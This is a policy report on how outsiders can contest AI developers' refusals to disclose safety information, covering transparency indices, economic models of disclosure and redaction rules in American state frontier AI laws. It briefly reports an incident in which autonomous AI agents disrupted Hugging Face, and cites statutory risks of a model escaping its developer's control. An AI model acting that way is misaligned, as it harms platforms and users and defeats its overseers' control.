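# How Outsiders Can Challenge AI Developers' Refusals to Disclose Safety Information

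## What safety information do AI developers withhold, and who asks for it?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that take a great deal of data and computing power to train and that many other products run on. Policy writers call the most capable ones frontier models. Before releasing such a model, a developer tests, for example, whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon, and decides which protections to add. After release, the developer keeps some record of what goes wrong. Safety information covers evaluation results and methods, risk assessments, safeguards, incident records and safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for assessing and managing severe risks.

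Nearly all safety information about an AI model starts out in the developer's files. Outsiders can use the finished model, and researchers can probe it, but they cannot see which tests the company ran, including any it did not disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices and testing before release. A requester, meaning anyone outside the developer who asks for safety information, therefore depends on the company's goodwill or on a legal rule that requires it to answer.

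### What developers publish and what they keep

Developers disclose more of their evaluation results than of any other safety information. They publish these results in a model card or system card that accompanies a release. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covered biological risk, cybersecurity and deception, and described attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Most cards contain much less. In the same review of 100 model cards, technical categories appeared in more than 90%, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Chinese developers publish even less. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, as The Indian Express reported in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.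 The firm gave no comparable figure for American companies, and the Chinese companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Developers everywhere mostly keep their evaluation methods private, including the exact prompts and the scoring code.

In a risk assessment, a company uses test scores to reach a decision. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 13 developers, notes that several companies concluded they could release a model only with added protections against biological misuse. The public usually gets a summary of such conclusions without the reasoning behind them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public accounts tend to leave out the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, and whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

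Safeguards include both filters that block dangerous requests and security measures that stop a thief from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Eight of the 13 developers in the Index describe those security measures, but far fewer publish evidence that their safeguards work.

Incident records are even less complete. The AI Incident Database, a public register, listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), but it can include only incidents that somebody reported. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, found that providers report child sexual abuse material, but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

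Safety frameworks are public by definition, but their commitments to outsiders vary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that NVIDIA's contains a commitment to warn other developers, but not governments, of hazards that carry severe risk. Only internal records can show whether a company followed its framework.

### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index is the most systematic measurement of these gaps. Its third edition, published in December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 on its use after release. Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, the team compiled reports on another six from public sources, and ten did not take part. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreed 89.4%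 of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company could then object, and the objections and clarifications raised scores by almost ten points on average.

Even so, the average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages should be compared with care, because 55 of the indicators are new, only nine are unchanged, and the list of companies differs. Press coverage has nonetheless emphasized the fall. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, which suggests a real decline, although they too faced a harder test. Comparing what one company disclosed on the same subject in each edition gives clearer evidence. In 2024, OpenAI could cite its GPT-4 system card, which described in detail how reviewers and automated classifiers enforced its usage policy. The system card for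 o3, the model in the 2025 edition, has much less on the subject.

The figures on reproducibility matter most to anyone who wants to check a safety claim. Wan and colleagues counted a test as reproducible only if the developer had released the code and prompts an outsider needs to rerun it.

| What the test measures | Developers that publish results | Developers that publish code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
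| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs, IBM) |
| Risks | 4 of 13 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) | 1 (IBM) |
| Effect of safeguards | 3 of 13 (Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) | 0 |

Outsiders could therefore rerun only one developer's risk tests, and they could not rerun any developer's tests of safeguards. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that figure, a high score may just mean that the model had seen the answers.

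Developers have good reason to withhold some test materials. Publishing prompts that elicit help with a pathogen could be dangerous, while the prompts for IBM's published risk tests, which cover things like explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal information, can do little harm. But the risk of misuse hardly justifies withholding materials for capability tests in general, and ten of the twelve developers that publish capability results withhold what outsiders would need to check them.

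The scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, which developers have since replaced. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented them as current in October 2026.

### Who asks, and what they need

Academics want to rerun tests and vary them. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, interviewed researchers and examined the access schemes of six developers. Researchers could often query a model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), but many could not access the base model or the content filters. Most developers gave no assurance that the model would stay the same between experiments. Developers also chose who got access, and could favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

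Journalists need documents more than access. They can compare a test report or an incident log with a company's public statements. Campaign groups need similar documents, and often data on how people use a product. Two such groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Microsoft for data on public use of its Copilot assistant.

A business customer that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it wants test results relevant to its use and a clear account of the safeguards. It can also make disclosure a condition of buying. That may be why the four developers in the Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged more than double the score of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers (though Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39).

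An injured person needs information that is narrower and harder to get about what the developer knew of a particular fault and when. System cards rarely include this, but internal messages and test logs from before the injury might.

Legislators want to know about patterns across the industry so they can decide whether a problem needs a law. Regulators and other public authorities need enough detail about one company to judge its conduct, and sometimes need the model itself, which they do not get automatically. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). About two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get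 new models from either company.

### How developers refuse, and on what grounds

Anthropic denied the institute's request outright. A developer can also refuse by redacting information, delaying unreasonably, or setting a condition that the requester cannot meet. These refusals are harder to recognise because the developer appears to be cooperating.

OpenAI usually removes confidential information even from the reports of evaluators it has invited in, according to РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Ukrainian outlet's summary of a Reuters story. In the evaluators' report on an incident in which autonomous AI agents disrupted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI removed non-public data and changed the structure, tone and emphasis, though the evaluators maintained that their main conclusions remained intact. Delaying publication can withhold safety information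 just as effectively. Of the 31 Chinese models with a published safety result, only nine had one by launch, when a customer would most want it.

Developers usually set conditions on outside assessments by contract. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke agreements, rarely visible to the public, that let developers influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, and one measure under consideration would stop evaluators from working for competing laboratories at the same time. Academics who must be free to publish, or small firms that depend on several clients, may have to refuse such terms. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter demanding full independence for evaluators and protection from retaliation.

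Outsiders also never hear about some tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI tests, has an entry for the "file-drawer" risk that evaluators run a test and never report it. Requesters cannot contest a refusal to release a document if they don't know it exists.

Developers usually refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, security, personal data, legal privilege or national security. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because its owner keeps it secret. For 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic responded that the information is proprietary. Google gave fuller reasons, arguing for example that a figure for computing power looks harmless alone but, combined with a model's size and design, could let a competitor or an attacker work out the rest. This argument is serious, and it is awkward for requesters because it can justify withholding almost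 any single fact.

A developer that cites security as a reason not to publish is claiming that publication would help an attacker, and sometimes it clearly would. Yet Anthropic and Google, which cite security to justify withholding other information, both disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights to earn the point for that indicator. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure at that level reduces security little or not at all, which shows that the risk depends on how much detail a developer publishes, not just on the subject.

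Personal data is mostly an issue with incident records, which may contain a user's conversations or medical history. It normally justifies removing names and identifying details, but seldom withholding the whole record. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. If a developer's lawyers commissioned an incident investigation, the developer may claim privilege over the findings, but telling a lawyer the underlying facts does not make those facts privileged. National security covers information that could help a hostile state or expose a government's methods. The government may insist on keeping this information secret even when the developer would have published it.

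A developer may have several grounds for withholding one paragraph of a report and none for withholding the next. According to РБК-Украина, researchers complain that what companies call trade secrets is often also the evidence of danger. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They propose that independent auditors read the full material and the public read a summary. This is a version of structured access, in which selected outsiders see sensitive information under limits on what they may copy or publish.

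### A duty to publish and a right to ask

Two kinds of legal rule can require a developer to disclose information. A publication duty requires it to publish specified information without being asked. A right of request entitles a particular person who asks for information to receive either the information or the reasons for refusing it. Bommasani and colleagues start with publication duties and add whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

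Suppose a statute requires developers to publish a summary of each risk assessment but lets them redact what they think necessary, roughly as some American state AI laws do. If a researcher suspects that a summary leaves out a failed test, she can do little more than write to the regulator or a newspaper, unless the statute also lets her sue. The regulator can decline to investigate, the developer need not reply, and nobody has to tell her what the redacted passage was about.

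Someone with a right to request a document can name the one she wants, and the developer then has a deadline to respond. Failing to respond in time is a breach. If the developer refuses, it must state a ground, and she can ask a court or regulator to check whether that ground applies to the document.

Freedom-of-information law in the United States gives people a right to request records from government agencies, but not from companies. Agencies may still withhold records. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records about the federal government's voluntary AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government. The government then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The lawsuit and the agreement still gave the group a basis for challenging that refusal.

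Rights of request also have drawbacks. Competitors can use them to seek secrets, answering takes staff time, and the information may reach only the person who asked. A duty to publish gives everyone the same text at once, and requesters who have read it know better what to ask for next. Recent policy has often created neither a right of request nor a duty to publish. Partnership on AI observes that voluntary commitments and new legislation increasingly focus on non-public disclosure, which may inform officials without informing the public.

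### Five questions for any contest procedure

The value of a right to contest a refusal depends on the procedure for using it. Suppose a researcher asks for the method of a biological-risk test and receives a redacted page. Whether she can learn more depends on five things.

1. Who may challenge? A rule that admits only regulators or approved academics shuts out journalists and injured people. One that admits everybody also admits the developer's rivals.
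2. Who decides? It could be the developer itself on review, a regulator, a judge or an independent expert. Whoever it is has to be able to read the hidden passage and understand it.
3. Who bears the burden of proof? The researcher has not seen the passage, so she can hardly prove that the developer was wrong to hide it. If the burden lies with the developer, it must justify what it removed.
4. Who pays? A successful challenge yields a document, and usually no money from which to pay a lawyer.
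5. What follows a wrongful refusal? If the developer merely has to release what it should have released at the start, it has lost nothing by refusing except its own legal costs, and it has gained the time.

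## When does refusing pay for a developer?

A developer has no legal reason to release a document now if the worst consequence of refusing is having to release it later. It may still have a commercial reason, because outsiders might assume the worst about a company that stays silent. If they always did, developers would publish everything without being asked, and nobody would need a procedure for challenging refusals. In the early 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which this should happen, but AI safety information fails several of them.

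### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers cannot look inside, but they know the seller has counted the apples. The seller cannot lie, but she can say nothing or make a vague but true statement, such as that the box holds at least three apples.

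Suppose the seller doesn't say how many apples are in her box. A buyer can reason that if she had three, she would have said "at least three" to raise the price. The same reasoning rules out every other number above zero, so the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. Likewise, if she says "at least six", she must have exactly six, because with seven she would have said "at least seven". A seller who knows that buyers reason this way does best to state the true number.

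Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses first, the second-best then discloses to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down to the worst. Grossman shows that unravelling also applies to a monopolist, who has no better rival to be compared with. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them. Milgrom states that the result requires communication to cost nothing and the buyer to be able to detect that the salesman is withholding something.

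If this worked for AI, the developer with the best results on a biological-risk test would publish them, the next best would follow, and only the developer with the most dangerous model would keep quiet. Yet most developers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index published no risk-test results.

### Where the argument breaks down

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, many of them strong. One is that sellers know the quality of their own product, and Grossman adds that buyers know sellers have this knowledge. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an AI developer ran a particular safety test, so a developer that stays silent may have a bad result or no result.

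Suppose, in the apple example, that every number of apples is equally likely and that half of all sellers never counted. A silent seller might now simply not know the number, in which case the box holds 50 apples on average. A buyer should therefore value a silent seller's box at about 41 apples, and every seller who counted fewer than 41 will keep quiet. Even if nine sellers in ten have counted, the value only falls to about 24. Sellers who never counted also lose out, because buyers suspect them of hiding something. Milgrom mentions but does not analyse the case in which the buyer cannot verify how much data the salesman holds, which is the normal case for AI. A rule that made developers list the tests they had run, even without the results, would make silence about a result much stronger evidence that it was bad.

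Disclosure also has drawbacks for the developer. Dranove and Jin describe two earlier models in which only sellers above some level of quality disclose, because the others would gain less from disclosing than they would spend on it. An AI developer has to prepare documents and check them for dangerous details, and disclosing them may give a rival useful information. A developer that publishes a good result for one model can also expect questions if it publishes nothing for the next, so one that is unsure of its future scores has a reason never to start publishing.

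Some bad news hurts a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why all cigarette manufacturers, even those with less harmful cigarettes, were reluctant to disclose long-term harm. An AI developer with the safest model might hesitate for the same reason, if customers would mainly learn from its results that all such models are risky.

Developers can also choose which results to report. In a second version of his model, Milgrom supposes that the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's pieces of data, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst thing he was told, but he never learns how much worse it is. Outsiders may be worse off than this buyer, who knows how many pieces of data there are.

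Finally, readers have to be suspicious of silence, and many aren't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experimental game in which one player could disclose private information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the informed players predicted this accurately, and they withheld more when they expected less suspicion. A company that buys AI services every year may get such feedback, but most members of the public never find out what a missing test result would have shown.

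### A simple model of refusal

Outsiders' suspicion is therefore a real cost of refusing, but often a small one. The other cost is whatever the law imposes, and a developer only pays that if somebody challenges the refusal and wins. Refusing pays when

*G* > *q* × *s* × *F* + *I*

Here *G* is what the developer gains from secrecy, such as a lead over rivals or sales it would lose if customers read a bad result. The chance that somebody challenges the refusal is *q*, and the chance that the challenge succeeds is *s*. *F* is the penalty and costs the developer bears if it does. *I* is what the developer loses because of what outsiders infer from the refusal.

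In an invented example, secrecy is worth $20 million to the developer, one refusal in ten draws a challenge, half of the challenges succeed, and outsiders infer nothing from a refusal. A $1 million penalty would then cost the developer an average of only $50,000 per refusal, because it would apply to one refusal in 20. To make refusing unprofitable, the penalty *F* would have to reach $400 million. If eight refusals in ten drew a challenge, $50 million would be enough.

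Suspicion lowers these figures. If customers who notice the refusal withdraw $15 million of business, the law only has to supply the remaining $5 million of deterrence. The necessary penalty falls to $100 million when challenges are rare and to $12.5 million when they are common. A journalist who reports a refusal prominently can therefore provide some of the deterrence that a fine would. Reporting deters less when most of the industry is silent on the same subject, because no developer stands out.

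These quantities depend on the details of the procedure. The rules about who may challenge and the cost of a lawsuit both affect *q*, and the burden of proof affects *s*.

In practice, *q* can be low. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American food labels, which people often hold up as a model for AI transparency. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nonetheless stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. These companies gave wrong information instead of refusing to give any, but the incentive is much the same, because a company that expects nobody to check has little reason to fear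 the penalty.

The formula is crude. A developer pays its lawyers even when it wins, which adds something to the cost of refusing. One successful challenge may also encourage others, so a developer with many similar refusals has more at stake in each case than the formula includes. Companies don't always calculate like this, and some of their staff may want to publish for reasons other than money. Still, even a very large penalty deters little when challenges are rare.

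### The value of delay

In the formula, the developer keeps all of *G* even when it loses. This is accurate if the decision comes after the information has lost its commercial value. That can happen quickly in AI because developers replace their leading models within months. A customer who obtains a test report on last year's model learns little about the one now on sale.

A fast decision reduces what a developer gains by refusing. Suppose the $20 million comes in evenly over the eight months a model is on the market, and a successful challenge forces disclosure after two months. The developer loses the last six months of secrecy, worth $15 million, on top of the penalty. If every refusal were successfully challenged, a $5 million penalty would then be enough, compared with $20 million under a slow procedure. But speed does little when challenges are rare. At the original odds of one in 20,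 it lowers the necessary penalty only from $400 million to $385 million.

A developer can gain from delay without refusing. It can promise a report, publish it after launch and face no challenge in between, because a requester would struggle to show that a delay of a few weeks was unreasonable. A legal deadline tied to the release date would remove the need to show this.

Some information keeps its value longer. A method for testing one model often works on its successor, so a researcher or a competitor may still want it a year later. An injured person who needs to show what the developer knew in March can use a March test log at any time, so the developer may still fear liability after it has replaced the model.

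### When a penalty is cheaper than the truth

Shen and colleagues examine this fear in the case of training data. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they used, including whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. An honest summary could give a copyright owner grounds to sue. They argue that a developer may rationally prefer to break the transparency law because the risk from doing so is smaller than the risk of a copyright suit.

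The way AB 2013 would be enforced makes it plausible that refusing to disclose pays. The law doesn't name an enforcement agency, so the job will probably fall to the state's attorney general under California's Unfair Competition Law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private claimants must show that the failure to disclose itself caused them injury and financial loss, and they can seek only an injunction or restitution, not the penalties. Somebody whose book ended up in a training set would do better to sue for copyright infringement, and would then be asking for the facts the developer left out.

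In the formula, avoided liability is part of *G*. If an honest disclosure would cost the developer $20 million in other lawsuits, the state would have to prove 8,000 separate violations at the maximum penalty to match that amount.

The argument about training data applies less well to safety tests. A list of training sources identifies people with a claim, but a bad test result gives no one a claim until the model hurts someone. The result may then show that the developer knew of the danger, which could hurt the developer more than a copyright claim would. Some results also help the developer, because a record of careful testing is evidence of reasonable care. Fear of liability therefore gives a developer the most reason to withhold results that show a problem it did nothing about, and those are the results outsiders most need to see.

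Developers' disclosures under AB 2013 suggest that they often don't need to refuse openly. OpenAI posted a short document naming broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google posted a brief statement covering services from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that some datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to guarantee the protection of copyright or personal data. This doesn't prove that the developers meant to withhold information, since the statute requires only a high-level summary. But a vague document serves a developer better than silence because it makes a breach harder for a challenger to prove and leaves no obvious gap to make outsiders suspicious.

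### Choosing which result to disclose

A developer can disclose a great deal and still mislead. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many models can be about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases. A company with an interest in one case can therefore look for a model that gives the answer it wants.

Chou and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In hard manipulation, the company edits the numbers inside a trained model until a chosen prediction changes. In soft manipulation, it trains many models with defensible settings and keeps the one that suits it. They tested both on four standard datasets about credit, income and reoffending. To imitate soft manipulation, they trained roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and counted the people for whom the decision was reversed by at least one model that scored within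 1% of an honestly chosen model. The share was 4.6% for the income data, 12.8% for home-equity loans, 38.4% for criminal defendants and 48.5% for German credit applicants. Requiring the models to do well on several measures at once lowered these shares, but the share for German credit applicants was still 35%.

Their analysis of what an auditor would notice bears directly on disclosure law.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model (hard manipulation) | Selected model (soft manipulation) |
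|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Goes unnoticed | Goes unnoticed |
| Also the chance to query the model | Goes unnoticed | Goes unnoticed |
| Also the training data and code | Auditor can detect it | Goes unnoticed |
| Also a plan registered in advance | Auditor can detect it | Auditor can detect it |

Full access to data and code doesn't reveal soft manipulation, because the code does produce the chosen model and the auditor never sees the models that the company discarded. Chou and colleagues assume that companies, like Grossman's seller, avoid outright lies for fear of severe penalties. Selecting among models is attractive under that assumption because it doesn't require lying.

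None of the systems tested was a frontier language model, so the percentages don't apply to those models, but the logic probably does. A developer testing whether its model can help with a cyberattack chooses the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. It could try several reasonable combinations and publish only the most reassuring result. An outsider who reran the test with the published code and prompts would get the same result but learn nothing about the other runs. Reproducible tests are rare, and even they can't show whether the published result was typical.

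Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which means committing to an analysis plan before seeing the results, as drug companies do for clinical trials. They mapped 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and found no setting that requires pre-registration for models. They doubt that it suits products that change constantly, and suggest that companies keep dated versions of such products so that anyone who disputes a decision can examine the model that made it. A safety test before release is closer to a single experiment, so a developer could register a plan for it without committing to anything about later updates. A requester could then ask for every result the plan covers.

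### Good reasons to refuse

Some secrecy benefits other people as well as the developer. A description of an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard may help attackers more than anyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release risky AI models, says that research on software flaws treats disclosure as a question of timing, controlled by whoever can supply the fix. If the same reasoning applies to AI safeguards, a developer has good grounds to withhold the description until it has repaired the weakness, and much weaker grounds afterwards. The study also argues that as AI makes searching for flaws cheaper, attackers will find them with or without disclosure, so secrecy will offer less protection than it used to.

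If a developer publishes its test questions, they may end up in the training data of later models, which will then score well without being any safer. This is a reason to keep the questions off the internet, but not to withhold them from an examiner who agrees not to copy them. Protecting a trade secret or a user's privacy can also be a good reason to withhold information.

Dranove and Jin report that when sellers withhold information only because disclosing it is expensive, a law requiring disclosure costs society more than it is worth. But that conclusion comes from a model of buyers and sellers, and a dangerous AI system can harm people who never bought anything.

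The case for very large penalties is complicated because they also put pressure on developers with good reasons to refuse. Suppose that eight refusals in ten are challenged and the penalty is $50 million, as in the earlier example. If the decision-maker mistakenly overturns one well-founded refusal in 20, refusing costs an honest developer an expected $2 million. If the decision-maker mistakenly overturns one in four, the expected cost is $10 million. A developer might then release material that it ought to have withheld, particularly since people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from misuse. Larger penalties therefore make it more important that someone competent reads the disputed passage.

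### Would forced disclosure discourage testing?

A developer can also avoid releasing a bad result by never producing it. Dranove and Jin summarise two theoretical papers, by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and by Shavell (1994), which show that when information is costly to acquire, compulsory disclosure can lead sellers to collect less of it. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found.

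An AI developer could do the same with tests for dangerous capabilities. It could also keep testing but write less down, discuss worrying results in meetings instead of reports, or run the investigation through its lawyers in the hope of claiming privilege. Outsiders would then be worse off than before, and so would the developer's own safety staff, who need written records to compare one model with the next.

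One answer is to require developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results. If the law names the tests a developer must run before release, skipping one is itself a breach and gains the developer nothing. Outsiders would also know which results should exist, so withholding one would again look like bad news. A duty to keep dated records would make it riskier for developers to rely on conversation alone. Developers also have their own reasons to test. They need to know whether a safeguard works before customers rely on it, and a developer that avoided learning of a danger may look worse in court than one that found it and responded.

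This answer works better for routine tests than for exploratory ones. No legislator can list in advance the experiment that will uncover a new kind of failure, and a developer that must publish everything it finds has some reason to stop testing once it has completed the required tests. Dranove and Jin describe a related danger that companies will improve the aspects of quality they have to report and neglect the rest. We can't tell from the theory how large either effect would be among AI developers.

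The objection is stronger against a right of request than against a publication duty that names particular tests. A right of request usually covers only existing documents, so a developer can defeat it by not writing them, while the publication duty forces the developer to create them. Legislators who want to protect exploratory work could let developers report it confidentially to a regulator first, and limit public disclosure to the required tests and any danger the developer has confirmed.

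## Can outsiders challenge redactions under American state AI laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety information. Each law lets developers redact parts of what they publish, and none gives anyone outside government a right to contest the redactions. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty under these laws for an unjustified redaction, and the laws do not require the attorney general to act.

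### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and its text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it doesn't require developers to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until a year later.

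The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents.

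These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives one teenager dangerous advice falls outside the definition, so the framework does not have to mention that danger.

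A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. The laws require only summaries of the assessments, so a developer can comply without releasing its prompts or scoring code.

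The redaction clauses in the three laws have nearly identical wording. A developer may make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

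| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a large developer must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same, but the framework must be "in detail" | The same as California, plus a yearly audit report |
| What it may redact | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | The same | The same |
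| What justification it owes | A description of the redaction and the reason for it, where secrecy allows | The same | The same |
| Who has a stated right to the unredacted text | Nobody | Nobody | The auditor |
| Who can sue for a penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
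| Can a member of the public contest a redaction? | No | No | No |

None of the penalty clauses mentions redactions. An attorney general who thought a developer had redacted too much would have to argue that it had failed to publish a "compliant document", because the law permits only necessary redactions. That argument is plausible, but the laws don't specify who has to prove that a redaction was necessary, and the side that sues normally has to prove its case. They also don't specify whether ten unjustified redactions in one document count as ten violations or one. The penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have to publish transparency reports, but these laws set no penalty for redacting too much of them.

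The penalties are small for these companies. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue that brought it under the law. The final amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The same amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

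New York's and Illinois's laws expressly rule out a private right of action, so private parties cannot sue under them. California's law reserves its penalties for the attorney general but does not expressly rule out private suits. Somebody might therefore try to sue over a redaction under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but a private claimant must have lost money because of the breach, which is also the obstacle under AB 2013, the training-data law. Few readers of a safety report could show that a redaction caused them such a loss.

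Short of suing, a reader can ask the developer for the missing passage, since each law requires the transparency report to include a way to contact it. The developer doesn't have to answer. All three states must also set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports, but they "may" review those from the public.

### Why untested redactions stand

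Hattingh (2025), a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, pointed out this gap two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, he examined draft bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. He accepted that developers have valuable secrets that the law should protect, but objected that nobody would check whether the material they removed was secret.

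The argument starts from the breadth of the legal definition of a trade secret. An AI developer's trade secrets could include its training data, its system prompts (standing instructions to a model), its knowledge of which methods failed, and even the fact that it is working on a particular capability. Whether something qualifies often becomes clear only when two sides argue about it in court. Until then, a company has good reason to treat doubtful cases as secrets. If nobody can challenge a redaction in court, the doubtful cases are never resolved, and every redaction is in effect presumed valid.

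The duty to justify redactions does little to prevent this, because neither the bills nor the final laws set a standard for a sufficient justification. A developer could write that it had removed a "proprietary evaluation method". Readers would learn that a method existed, but couldn't judge whether disclosing it would help a competitor.

Hattingh also describes a harder case, in which the secret is genuine. Suppose a developer invents a very efficient safety test that a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The developer could then redact its entire account of the test and still comply with the law. The public couldn't judge whether the test was any good, even though the developer had relied on it to declare the model safe. More scrutiny of false secrecy claims wouldn't solve this, because the developer's claim would be true.

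### Hattingh's two remedies

Hattingh proposes a public-interest limit on the protection of genuine trade secrets. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, but it could still withhold that information for another reason, such as public safety. The law could also list things that always stay secret, such as model weights, and things that a developer must always disclose, such as enough about its testing techniques for readers to judge whether they are adequate. In the example of the efficient test, the developer would have to explain the method well enough for outsiders to assess it, even if that helped a competitor.

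Such a limit has precedents. Hattingh cites a California statute that excludes certain health and safety data from trade-secret protection, and a Pennsylvania law on storage tanks that can require a company to disclose information about public health or safety even when it is a trade secret.

For doubtful claims, he proposes that the developer send its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer would get a hearing and could suggest another way of disclosing the information. It would then publish a corrected version. Legislators could decide how much the developer has to prove, whether the review is compulsory, and whether an independent body should carry it out. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals have a similar procedure and also let members of the public petition for a review.

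Hattingh considers the public-interest limit more important, partly because it would warn developers early that they may have to disclose some secrets. That warning could help the state if developers later brought a constitutional challenge. But he admits that without a procedure the limit might make little difference to what companies redact. The procedure matters more to a requester, because the limit is of little use to her unless someone applies it. But his draft puts the attorney general in charge of the challenge, so a biologist who noticed that a risk summary skipped an obvious test would still have to persuade a government lawyer to raise it.

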